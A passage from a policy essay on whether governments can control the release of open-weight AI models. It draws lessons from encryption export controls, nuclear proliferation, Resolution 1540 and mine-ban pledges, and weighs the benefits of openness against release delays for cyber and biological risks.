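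The United States has tried to control software that anyone could copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, when American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence. Copies soon spread abroad. Officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Unlike PGP, which one person could write, a frontier model takes a large company to train. Governments therefore have a chance to act on AI before release that they did not have with encryption.

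The Khan network left a similar problem. Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to a family that had worked for Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure no other copies existed. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with a model's weights needs only legally sold computer hardware to use them.

### Could Resolution 1540 or the mine pledges work for AI?

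Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem, because it requires every state to prohibit terrorists from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. The resolution's definition of "related materials" also includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design such weapons. A government could put model weights on its list, but it could not account for and secure a file that thousands of people had copied. An American export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

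A new Council resolution could instead require every state to have dangerous models tested before release. Binding every state would help, because a single permissive country could let its developers publish a model to the whole world. But the permanent members accepted Resolution 1540 because it restricted other people. A rule on release would restrict Chinese and American companies, and either government could veto it. Governments could agree much more easily on a duty to outlaw the use of AI in serious attacks by non-state actors, but such laws would act only against people the police could find.

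Geneva Call's method would work only for organised groups. A rebel movement could promise not to use autonomous weapons against people, for example, and its leaders could order its fighters to comply. Inspectors watched the Polisario Front destroy its mines, but they could not verify the destruction of software in the same way, because the group could keep a copy. Anonymous users have no leader who could sign for them. The nearest equivalent would be a pledge by websites that host models to refuse untested ones, which would stop casual users but not people who share files privately.

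### Openness and the value of a delay

AISI sets out the advantages of open-weight models alongside their risks. Organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow. In 2026, American export controls took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, which gave foreign users a practical reason to want models that no government could switch off.

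*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that restricting open models would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security. The think tank also suspects closed developers of calling their more open competitors risky. Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used one to defend itself, but also reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

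These benefits are a strong argument against banning open models, but a weaker one against delaying the release of the most capable ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its developer published the weights. A six-month delay would have put it about eight months behind, and users would have had older open models in the meantime. The delay would mainly hurt open developers, which would lose customers to closed rivals.

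A delay can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model with similar hacking abilities, arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from the argument that delay helps defenders, but AISI also describes the gap as preparation time.

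Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders therefore benefit from a delay only if, after finding a flaw, they distribute and install the fix quickly, which hospitals and small businesses often struggle to do.

A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Scientists had a COVID-19 vaccine design by mid-January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until that December. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for a pathogen that an attacker has yet to design. If a model could substantially help someone make such a pathogen, governments would need to prevent the release of its weights, at least until developers could remove that ability in a way that users could not reverse.
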